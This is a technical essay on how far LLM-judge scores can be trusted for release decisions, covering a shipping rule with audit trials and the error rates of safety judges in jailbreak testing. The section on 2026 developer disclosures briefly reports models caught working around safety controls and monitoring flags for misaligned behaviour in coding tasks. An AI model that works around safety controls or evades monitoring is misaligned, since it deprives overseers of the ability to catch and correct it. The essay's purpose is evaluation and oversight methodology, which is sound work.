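A benchmark can rank models well because they often differ greatly in ability. That success is weak evidence that it can rank two versions of one product that differ by a few points.

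### From a score gain to a decision

Schultzberg's rule uses past changes for which the team has both a score change and a live result. It assumes that the true score changes and true live effects follow a joint normal distribution. Let M be the average and V the variance of each, with subscript S for scores and Y for live effects, and let C be their covariance. If a new change has a measured score gain of x with standard error σ, then:

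predicted live effect = M_Y + (x − M_S) × C / (V_S + σ²)

remaining variance = V_Y − C² / (V_S + σ²)

For at most a 5% chance that the change doesn't help, the predicted effect must be at least 1.645 remaining standard deviations above zero. Solving for x gives the smallest gain that the team can ship without a trial:

score gain needed = M_S + (1.645 × remaining standard deviation − M_Y) × (V_S + σ²) / C

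Replacing 1.645 with −1.645 gives a second, lower threshold. If the score is below it, the team can drop the change with at most a 5% chance that it would have helped. If the score is between the two thresholds, the team runs an A/B test.

In Schultzberg's example, the live outcome is the share of support tickets that the assistant resolves without a handover to a person or a repeat contact within seven days. Past score changes average 0.5 points with a variance of 4, and live effects average 0.05 points with a variance of 0.09. Score changes explain 60% of the variance in live effects, so C is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09), or 0.465.

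With a standard error of 1 point, each extra point of score raises the predicted live effect by 0.465 / 5 = 0.093 points. The remaining variance is 0.0468, which is a standard deviation of 0.216, so the predicted effect must be at least 1.645 × 0.216 = 0.356 points. The team therefore needs a score gain of 0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05) / 0.093, or about 3.8 points.

| Standard error of the score change | Live effect predicted by each extra point | Predicted effect needed | Score gain needed | Changes shipped without a trial |
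|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.116 | 0.31 | 2.76 | 13% |
| 1 point | 0.093 | 0.36 | 3.79 | 7% |
| 2 points | 0.058 | 0.41 | 6.75 | 1.4% |

The required gain grows quickly because a large measured gain is partly luck. At a standard error of 2 points, half of the variance in measured score changes is noise, so each point of measured gain predicts half as much live benefit as it would without noise. The live effect is also less certain, so the predicted effect must be about a third larger to justify release.

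A statistically significant gain may therefore be too small to justify releasing the change. In the earlier paired-comparison example, a 4-point lead on 500 prompts had a standard error of 1.8 points and just reached significance. Under this rule the team would need a 5.9-point gain, and a 4-point gain would leave a 13% chance that the change doesn't help. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,600 prompts.

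Even then, the rule settles few decisions without a trial. At a standard error of 1 point and a 5% limit, it ships 7% of changes, drops 2.5% and sends the other 90% to trials. With a 10% limit, it ships gains above 2.94 points and drops changes below −3.02 points, which settles about 20% of cases. The limit caps the risk of each shipped change, so the average risk is lower, at about 2.5% under the 5% limit and 5% under the 10% limit.

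The required gain also depends on how often the team's changes succeed. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) reports that Spotify reverses 42% of its experiments after detecting harm to metrics it wants to protect. In the example, 57% of changes have a positive live effect. If the average live effect were −0.1 points instead of 0.05, only 37% would, and the required gain at a standard error of 1 point would rise from 3.8 to 5.4 points.

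### How noise hides the relationship in past launches

A team never sees the true effects of its past changes, only estimates from finite tests. In the example, the historical score changes have a standard error of 1 point and the A/B results one of 0.3 points. This noise raises the variance of the measured score changes from 4 to 5 and that of the measured live effects from 0.09 to 0.18, but leaves the covariance the same if the two sets of errors are independent. Only 4/5 of the variance in scores and half of the variance in live results is real, so the share of variance that the scores appear to explain is:

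0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that saw 24% might abandon a judge whose true figure is 60%. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from each measured variance, which brings 5 back to 4 and 0.18 back to 0.09.

The correction works well on average but needs a long launch history. In simulations with a 5% limit, about 3% of the changes shipped under the estimated rule didn't help. But the estimated rule broke the limit in 20% of simulated histories with 100 launches, 13% of those with 200, and 6% of those with 400. In the worst case, 17% of shipped changes didn't help.

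Two common practices can also make a judge look too good:

- **Scoring the same sessions twice.** If the judge grades the live sessions that also supply the A/B result, the errors in the two measurements may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimated share of variance explained rose from 60% to 98%.
- **Testing only promising changes.** If the team ran trials only on changes that had passed an earlier score check, the measured scores have less variance than usual. Subtracting the noise can then remove too much, and in one of Schultzberg's examples the estimate rose from 60% to 100%. Correcting this requires knowing the old screening rule.

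### When the judge is stricter on one version

If a judge has the same error rates on both versions, its errors only shrink the measured gain, and rescaling can correct this. If the error rates differ, they can turn a real gain into a measured loss, as in the earlier comparison of two models. Suppose a change raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge's specificity is 0.95 on both versions, but its sensitivity falls from 0.90 on the old version to 0.87 on the new one, perhaps because of the new version's style. The measured pass rate then falls by 0.25 points, although the true rate rose by 2.

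Under the rule, that error only sends a good change to a trial, but an error in the other direction can let a change ship without one. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.93 on the new version, the 2-point gain would look like 4.3 points after the usual rescaling. With a standard error of 1 point, that would be enough to ship at the 5% limit. Human labels on answers from both versions would reveal the problem.

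### Whether the next change resembles past ones

The strongest assumption is that the new change comes from the same population as the past ones. A launch history may mix prompt edits, new retrieval methods and replacements of the underlying model, each with its own relationship between scores and outcomes.

Combining different kinds of product changes in one analysis can create a correlation between judge scores and live results that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose scores don't predict live results among prompt edits or among model replacements, but model replacements have both higher scores and better live results on average. The combined data will show a correlation. Schultzberg constructs a case like this in which scores explain 81% of the variance overall and none within either group.

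In a more realistic simulation, score changes explained 72% of the variance for prompt edits and 2% for model replacements. A rule based on both groups, with a 5% limit, shipped 9.8% of the model replacements, and 10.6% of those didn't help. A rule based on model replacements alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent all the replacements to trials.

Separating changes by type helps only if the team knows which types matter. In one set of simulations, Schultzberg drew one change in five from a hidden group with a weaker link between scores and outcomes. Of the changes shipped, 26% didn't help, though the limit was 10%. This was by far the worst result among the violations he tested in that set. The estimate of the overall relationship was still nearly correct, so a team couldn't have detected the problem from it.

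Even prompt edits may be too varied to treat as one group. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested prompt additions on two small models. Stricter output-format instructions improved data extraction for both. But adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut one model's passes from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a test of answering from retrieved documents.

The rule can also change how a team behaves. If developers keep revising a change until its score just passes the threshold, shipped changes will cluster just above it and their average risk will rise towards the limit. Developers may also find edits that raise the judge's score without helping users, which makes new changes unlike those in the launch history.

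### Checking the rule with audit trials

A team that follows the rule stops collecting the evidence needed to check it. With a 10% limit, the example team runs trials only on changes that move the score by between about −3.0 and 2.9 points. If larger gains stop helping users, the results of these trials can stay the same. Schultzberg proves that, without further assumptions, those results are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the changes shipped without a trial.

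His remedy is to A/B test a random share of the changes that the rule would ship. These audit trials can run alongside the release, so they use some traffic but don't delay it. In the example, shipped changes should improve the live outcome by 0.38 points on average, and an audit average well below that suggests the rule has stopped working.

Schultzberg simulated a team with 150 candidate changes per period. From the seventh period on, each point of true score gain beyond 2 points reduced the live effect by 0.08 points.

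| | No audits | 40% of shipped changes audited |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence monitored | Ordinary A/B tests | Audit trials |
| Runs in which the team detected the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Typical delay before detection | – | 3.5 periods |

Without audits, 31% of shipped changes didn't help, three times the promised limit, and the team released about six harmful changes per period. The monitor of ordinary trials was useless here because it raised alarms less often after the problem began than before, when it had raised false alarms in 4.7% of runs.

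The rule ships about 14% of changes at the 10% limit and drops 6%, so without audits the team would avoid about one trial in five. Auditing 40% of the shipped changes and none of the dropped ones reduces that to about one in seven. A lower audit rate would save more trials but take longer to reveal a problem.

### 183 headline changes that all went to live testing

Schultzberg also applied the rule to real data from Upworthy, a media site that showed random visitors different headlines for the same article. He used one headline change from each of 183 tests. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, scoring it five times from 0 to 100. The live outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

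Both measurements were fairly precise. About 93% of the variance in score changes and 74% of the variance in click effects was real rather than noise. But after correction for noise, score changes explained only 2.3% of the variance in click effects. Shipping at a 10% limit would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the rule all 183 changes went to live testing.

This is evidence that the rule is cautious when scores don't predict outcomes. It is weak evidence about whether judges can predict clicks, because the judge rated clarity, and a headline that hides the point may attract more clicks. Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten types, but each type had only 9 to 27 changes, too few to establish or rule out a relationship within it.

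*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether a judge could predict live results. For each of 330 past A/B tests, Gemini 3 Flash saw screenshots of both versions of a web page and predicted the winner. Its chance-corrected agreement with the actual winners was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. On tests with a statistically significant winner, agreement was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero.

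Repeating the judgments did not reveal the judge's errors. Of the 109 tests Dooskin set aside, 33 had a unanimous verdict from a panel of repeated judgments. An earlier run had covered 31 of these and made the same choice as the panel each time. Yet the unanimous verdicts were right on only 76% of the 33 tests, while always picking the new version would have been right on 94%.

### Production comparisons with live outcomes

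The most favourable published case comes from Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of a card-delivery assistant with the original. Versions with fewer judged failures had higher customer satisfaction. The best two cut failures by 20 to 25 points and raised the satisfaction measure by about 37 points. Another version, whose judged score barely improved, showed almost no gain in live use.

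Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline improvements will translate into live gains. Their evidence is weaker for small changes, because many of the versions in the study added major abilities, such as looking up a delivery or reissuing a card. The team had also used the judge scores to exclude unpromising versions, so it couldn't learn whether any of them would have done well.

The relationship between judge scores and satisfaction also differed between Nubank's products. An assistant for customers in debt raised satisfaction by 40 points, while judged failures fell by only 3.5 points. That is over 11 points of satisfaction per point of score, compared with less than 2 for card deliveries. The two products used different tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a rule based on one product would be wrong for the other.

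Microsoft's results were less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares 20 A/B tests of code-suggestion models with five offline benchmarks, three of which rely at least partly on an LLM judge. No relationship between the benchmark and A/B test results was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

On one of the judged benchmarks, models with higher scores had more of their suggestions dismissed by users, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.60 in the two phases of the project. The correlations with accepted suggestions were only 0.25 and 0.05. The benchmark may have rewarded making more suggestions, whether or not users wanted them. Another benchmark had the judge consider how users had reacted to earlier suggestions, and better scores on it correlated with fewer dismissals (−0.71 and −0.45).

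The study had at most ten trials per phase, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. But it clearly shows that a model's score isn't enough to decide whether to release a whole product. One model increased dismissals by 12% when Microsoft changed only the model, but reduced them by 10% when the team also changed how the editor displayed suggestions.

Li and colleagues at Meta have the largest set of comparisons, 489 from 27 experiments. Their main score came from a language model trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours, not from a prompted judge. In one group of experiments, 22 comparisons were between models of different capability tiers, and the score ranked the two models in the wrong order in all 22.

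They had already built a formula that combined this score with three other features, including the difference in tier. They then tested it, unchanged, on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments:

| | Original score | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| F1, all comparisons | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| F1, models of the same tier | 63.0% | 66.7% |

(F1 combines the share of the method's calls that were right with the share of real effects it found.)

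Most of the improvement came from correcting comparisons between tiers. Among models of the same tier, which is what developers usually compare, the gain over the original score could be due to chance. On another set of 157 comparisons, the formula had an F1 of 72.4%. The best of five other evaluators used at Meta, some model-based and some rule-based, had an F1 of 46.7%. Li and colleagues use the formula to choose which changes to test, and still require A/B tests for launches.

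In most reports on single products, judge scores and live outcomes move in the same direction, though companies may be less likely to publish failures. In *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026), versions with higher judged relevance also had more clicks and purchases, but the link was weaker for models trained on user engagement. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose gains in judge scores matched the results of a one-week trial. On one type of open-ended request, however, the scores showed almost no improvement, even though people strongly preferred the new version.

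Live outcomes can miss problems too. *SAGE* (2026) describes a fault in a search system that raised a judge-based measure of poor results by 40% in a week, while the closest measure of user behaviour barely moved. Short trials can also mislead. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), users' correction rates had risen after nine days, but the rise had disappeared by day 54. A model upgrade during the trial also affected the results far more than the feature did, and only a comparison group running at the same time could separate the two effects.

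### Starting without a long launch history

None of these companies has published enough independent launches to estimate Schultzberg's rule reliably. Nubank compared ten versions, Microsoft ran 20 trials and Meta 27, while 100 launches still produced an unsafe rule in a fifth of his simulations. Most teams should therefore use judge scores to decide which changes to test first, as Meta does and Spotify recommends, and build up the evidence as they go:

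1. For every A/B test, record the score change, the live effect, both standard errors and the type of change. Keep the judge and its prompt fixed, or re-score old versions when they change.
2. Include some randomly chosen changes with poor scores. Otherwise the history will contain only changes that the judge liked.
3. Define the types of change before looking at the relationship, and estimate it separately for each.
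4. Consider skipping trials for a type only after about 200 launches, and use a stricter limit than the risk the team can accept. Schultzberg's simulations suggest that even then the rule will sometimes break its limit.
5. Check the rule against launches that the team didn't use to estimate it, and begin audit trials on the day it takes effect.

The rule concerns the average effect on one outcome, so a change that passes it still has to meet any separate safety requirements.

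## Clearing a model on safety tests when failures are rare

Safety requirements often limit the failure rate, such as "at most 1% of test answers may be harmful". If real failures are rarer than the judge's mistakes, the measured failure rate depends mostly on the mistakes.

### Ten real failures and a 1% limit

Suppose a test produces 2,000 outputs, of which 10 are real failures. The judge catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs (a specificity of 98%).

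| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | 40 | 1,950 | 1,990 |
| Total | 49 | 1,951 | 2,000 |

The judge reports a failure rate of 2.4% when the true rate is 0.5%, so the model appears to exceed a limit that it easily meets. Only 9 of the judge's 49 flags (18%) identify real failures.

Almost no model could meet the limit with this judge, because even a model with no failures would get about 40 flags, twice the 20 that the limit allows. This problem can't be seen from the judge's overall accuracy. The judge is right on 98% of the outputs, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 99.5%.

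A better judge might wrongly flag only 0.5% of sound outputs. It would flag about 19 outputs on average, which is just inside the limit. But if its false alarms were independent, it would flag more than 20 in about three tests out of ten.

The Rogan-Gladen correction turns the reported 2.4% back into 0.5%, but only if the team knows the false alarm rate precisely. If that rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, the same 49 flags would give a corrected failure rate of 1.1%, and if it were 2.4%, the corrected rate would be less than 0.1%. Measuring the false alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labelled sound outputs, more than the whole test contains. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms would give the corrected rate a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

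### Reviewing the flagged outputs

At five minutes per output, people can check the 49 flagged outputs in about four hours, compared with 167 hours for all 2,000. If the reviewers are right every time, they remove the 40 false alarms and confirm 9 failures, a rate of 0.45%.

That figure is a minimum, because nobody has looked at the failure the judge missed. How far the true rate might be above it depends on the judge's sensitivity:

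| Share of failures the judge catches | Real failures if reviewers confirm 9 | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 60% | 15 | 0.75% |
| 45% | 20 | 1% |
| 30% | 30 | 1.5% |

The model meets the limit only if the judge catches at least 45% of failures. Reviewing the judge's flags can't show whether it does, and can make a poor judge look good. A judge that caught only 3 of the 10 failures would give a confirmed failure rate of 0.15%, which looks better than the good judge's 0.45%.

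### Reviewing a random sample of the rest

The missed failure is one of 1,951 unflagged outputs, so a random sample of them is unlikely to include it. Finding no failures in the sample would still put an upper limit on how many the judge is likely to have missed.

| Unflagged outputs reviewed | Chance of finding the one missed failure | Most missed failures still plausible if reviewers find none |
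|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 56 |
| 200 | 10% | 27 |
| 500 | 26% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 4 |

(The last column is a 95% upper limit.)

With 9 failures confirmed, the team can allow 11 more. To rule out 12 or more, people have to review about 430 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures, which brings the total to about 480 reviews, a quarter of the test set. The sample has a 22% chance of including the one missed failure, in which case the team would need more reviews to clear the model. Random review is a good way to show that a judge isn't missing many failures, but finding one particular dangerous answer this way takes far more reading. To have a 95% chance of finding the missed failure, people would have to read 1,854 of the 1,951 outputs.

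All of this concerns only the 2,000 outputs in the test. Even if people read every one and found exactly 10 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on new prompts of the same kind would be 0.24% to 0.92%.

A team can also measure the judge's sensitivity on a separate collection of known failures. The result applies to the new model only if its failures resemble those in the collection.

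### Judges used outside the conditions of their validation

Developers usually validate safety judges on a fixed set of answers, where agreement with people is high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) checks judges on answers from different models, subjects and test methods, including tests that try to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

The researchers used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One judge, a version of StrongREJECT, screened the answers, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the information in the answer was wrong. To check the ratings, the researchers reviewed 90 of the contractors' labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of them.

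People rated 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Nearly four in five flags were false alarms, close to the proportion in the worked example.

The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard 3) on 2,746 of the answers. Half of these were harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

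| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answers | On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B |
| Test method | JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Subject of the request | Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge |

AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A low value means moving the judge's cut-off won't help. The researchers picked those 41 requests because the judges had done well on them, so the 70% is probably a little too high for new answers.

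The errors also changed which test method looked most effective. In one case, the method with the highest success rate dropped to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. That method collected many answers per request and counted a success if the judge flagged any of them, which gave it many chances for a false alarm. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that a model has failed. Multiplying by the confirmed share corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures.

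The "coin flip" in the title describes the judges' accuracy only on answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Most answers in such tests are refusals or irrelevant, and these are easier to judge, so accuracy on a complete test would be much higher. The study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged ones. The judges are specialised classifiers, some built on models that are now several generations old.

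The selection does make the study a good test of using a second judge, instead of people, to check flagged outputs. The four judges did this badly, and combining them didn't help much because they often made the same mistakes. When three judges all got an answer wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

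### Two judges on the same 190 responses

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared two newer general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, as judges in *MUSE*, a platform for safety testing. Both models graded the same 190 responses at temperature zero with the same instruction. GPT-4o found full compliance with a harmful request in 12.1% of the responses, and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%.

With a limit of 10%, the model would pass with one judge and fail with the other. The gap comes from 14 responses that GPT-4o graded as full compliance and the other judge did not. Because all the disagreements go the same way, they look like a difference in strictness, which repeated grading wouldn't remove. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as the judge, partly because GPT-4o was one of the models being tested.

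They then compared GPT-5.2 with human labels on 140 other responses. It caught 94% of the responses that people labelled as full compliance, but people confirmed only 58% of its flags. Most of GPT-4o's extra flags on the 190 responses were therefore probably false alarms, though the study reports no human labels for them. GPT-5.2 may catch less than 94% in ordinary use, because the sample contained far fewer unflagged responses than a real test would.

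Wang and colleagues weighted the sample to match the full set of responses and estimated GPT-5.2's accuracy at 98%. As in the worked example, a judge can be that accurate even when many of its flags are wrong.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of a failure. Two people labelling the same 50 responses had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.56 on whether a response fully complied and 0.69 on whether it at least partially complied. In one type of multi-turn test, 28.5% of runs reached full compliance and 72.6% reached at least partial compliance. A release limit needs to specify whether partial compliance counts as a failure, with examples, before anyone debates the judge's reliability.

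Agreement between judges also depended on the type of test. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, agreed with GPT-5.2 about full compliance on 98.3% of responses to direct requests but only 62.1% of responses from multi-turn tests. Part of that drop occurred because WildGuard often counts partial compliance as harmful. Counting partial compliance as a failure for both judges raised agreement on the multi-turn responses to 77.9%.

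Missing verdicts can matter as much as wrong ones. In 38 of 6,900 multi-turn runs (0.55%), a content filter stopped the judge from grading and there was no backup label, so the researchers left those runs out. Omitting 0.55% of runs would make little difference to a failure rate of 28%, but that share is as large as the whole failure rate in the worked example. People checked 30 individual responses that the filter had blocked and found that all were refusals. A team with a strict limit should review every ungraded item or count it as a failure.

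### What developers disclosed about their graders in 2026

Developers automate this work mainly because of its scale. In August 2026, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents on its own systems, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Reading all 100,000 at five minutes each would take about 200 full-time reviewers. But reviewers can't tell from those 50 how many of the other flags are right, because the system selects them by priority, not at random.

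The other reason is that a fixed grader applies the same standard to every model, which is hard to achieve with a changing group of people. OpenAI's *evaluations hub*, a web page of safety results, describes an autograder that checks whether answers break the company's policies and whether the model refuses harmless requests. The standard stays the same only if the grader does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

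The GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for tests with a fixed set of adversarial prompts. It also describes a small drop on one category of image tests as not statistically significant. If these intervals come only from the spread of verdicts, they don't account for error from a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

On two sets of tests with malicious or conflicting instructions, the card reports that the model resisted 99.79% and 99.99% of attempts. Results this close to 100% are hard to interpret without the grader's error rates. If a judge scored the first set and wrongly flagged 0.2% of sound outputs, those errors would account for almost all of the measured failures. If the judge missed most real failures, the true failure rate could be several times higher than the measured one.

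In another test in the card, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in n attempts. With 50 attempts, the judge from the worked example would fail a perfectly safe model 64% of the time if the judge's errors are independent.

OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. False alarms usually make such improvements look smaller than they are. With the judge from the worked example, halving the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the flags by only 15%. Halving the flags therefore suggests a real improvement, unless the monitor's error rates differ between the two models.

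Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because of a misconfigured evaluation.

### Which decisions used the scores

OpenAI requires a model to go through an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, and the evaluation can block that use. The company has described its published safety evaluations in general as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). In an update to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

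Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured the effect on simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they would apply equally to a score below the threshold. A developer can avoid the suspicion that it questions only unwelcome results by deciding before the test what would make a result inconclusive.

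In the same card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after real incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a test of 2,000 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no cases, so a developer can't rely on a test of that size to find such behaviour. Anthropic also uses outside testers, whose findings contribute to its launch decisions.

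Human judgment has replaced test scores as the main evidence in at least one risk decision. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether its models could automate research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the models had reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A survey avoids errors by an automated grader, but 16 people is a small sample, and colleagues may share the same views about their employer's model.

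### An estimate that Claude led 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It presents the figure as information for the public, other organisations and governments, not as a release test. But the figure is based on Claude's ratings, and people may use it to decide how fast AI development should go.

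IT之家 describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages.
2. It organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 were the most specific.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude judge rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

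A separate judge keeps the investigation apart from the rating, but two copies of Claude may make the same mistakes. Claude could also overrate its own part in the work, or underrate contributions that people made in conversation and never wrote down.

The 26% estimate depends on how strictly the judge separates "led" from the category just below it. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so about 64% was in that lower category. A more lenient judge that moved one-tenth of that work up to "led" would raise the estimate to about 32%, and a slightly stricter one would lower it. Such differences in strictness are much too small to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, provided that Anthropic used the same judge and comparable records for both dates. The evidence for the increase is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact level.

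Outside reviewers can also disagree with a developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examines the company's August assessment using extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

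## Deciding when people must review, and how many items

Human review is worth buying when it could change the decision and the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a team plans to choose model A because a judge favoured it, but there is a 20% chance that model B is better. A wrong choice would cost $50,000, so the expected loss is $10,000. If 300 human reviews at $5 each would cut the chance of a wrong choice to 10%, the expected loss would fall by $5,000. The reviews would cost $1,500, so the team would be $3,500 better off on average. If a wrong choice cost less than $15,000, the same reviews would cost more than they saved on average.

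The review can help only if the reviewers favour B and the team switches. Reviewers who pick the better model 90% of the time would favour B in 26% of such reviews, and B would then have a 69% chance of being better. If they picked the better model only 75% of the time, B would have just a 43% chance of being better even when they favoured it. The team should then keep A whatever the reviewers found, so the review would have no benefit.

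Reviewers are more likely to identify the better model if they see more prompts. If people prefer the better model's answer on 53.7% of prompts, a majority of 300 reviews picks that model about 90% of the time. The table extends this example to other numbers of reviews, assuming the team follows the majority.

| Reviews | Cost | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
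|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 20% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 150 | $750 | 18% | $9,120 | $9,870 |
| 300 | $1,500 | 10% | $5,000 | $6,500 |
| 600 | $3,000 | 3.5% | $1,750 | $4,750 |
| 1,200 | $6,000 | 0.5% | $260 | $6,260 |

The total is lowest at about 640 reviews. A review of 150 prompts is hardly worth doing, because it is right only slightly more often than the judge.

The harm from a wrong choice is usually the hardest thing to estimate. It tends to be small when two models are nearly equal, so an uncertain result is not always a reason to pay for human review.

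Sometimes no plausible result of a human review would change the choice. Suppose B is so expensive to run that the team would choose it only if its pass rate were at least 10 points higher than A's. On 1,000 prompts, the judge puts B 15 points behind, with a 95% interval of 12 to 18 points. Even at the 12-point end of that interval, the judge would have to understate B's pass rate relative to A's by at least 22 points for A to be the wrong choice. In the biology test described earlier, where the judge favoured the wrong model, its error was 17.5 points. A review might show that B is closer to A than the judge's scores suggested, or even slightly ahead, but the team would still choose A.

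### Five signs that a review may be needed

Few teams can estimate these probabilities well, but they can watch for signs that the judge's result may be unsafe to use alone.

| Sign | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence interval includes the decision threshold | Too little data to settle the choice | A bias that shifts the whole interval |
| Two judges pick different winners | A result that depends on the choice of judge | Errors that both judges make |
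| The judge, its version or its prompt has changed | A possible change in standards | Changes that the provider doesn't announce |
| Nobody has checked the judge on this kind of task | A lack of evidence about its errors | Gradual changes within a familiar task |
| The harm can't be undone | A decision with high stakes | Small losses that add up |

If the interval includes the threshold and nothing else suggests a need for human review, judging more prompts may be a better use of money, since judge verdicts are cheap. Human review becomes necessary when the judge's possible bias is as large as the lead.

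Judges often disagree about single items, so the second sign should be disagreement about the overall winner. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support systems, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of comparisons, and on 82% to 91% of those where neither declared a tie.

Agreement between LLM judges is weaker evidence that their labels are correct than it may seem. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared the labels that five language models and three people assigned to messages. It measured agreement as the number of labels two raters shared, divided by the number that either had used. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.68 between models but averaged 0.30 between models and people. The models tended to interpret messages in similar ways that differed from the people's, so a second model would often have agreed with the first where the first departed from the human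 labels.

Teams sometimes have to change judges. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, tested whether models steer home buyers by race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), it says the risk of a provider withdrawing the judge model is a significant operational problem, and asks for written procedures for replacing the judge.

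To catch unannounced changes to the judge, a team can keep 200 human-labeled answers and have the judge re-grade them regularly. A judge with a flip rate of 5% would change about 10 verdicts by chance. It would change 17 or more only about 2% of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to investigate.

An LLM judge's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication that measured agreement between experts and LLM judges on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the replies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published research, found rates of agreement with experts from 66% to 96% across 13 studies.

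The last sign concerns the decision, so it applies even to a judge with a good record. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that accuracy counts all of an AI agent's failures equally, from a badly formatted result to a deleted production database. People should review irreversible actions before they happen. But a team that looks only for irreversible harm could overlook a $2 loss on 1% of a million replies, which totals $20,000.

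Problems can also exist without any of these signs. When NFHA's staff read the raw data from their housing test, they found invented content and broken prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. Reading a small random sample is therefore sensible even when nothing looks wrong. Random audit trials are useful after a release for the same reason.

### How judge scores reduce the number of reviews

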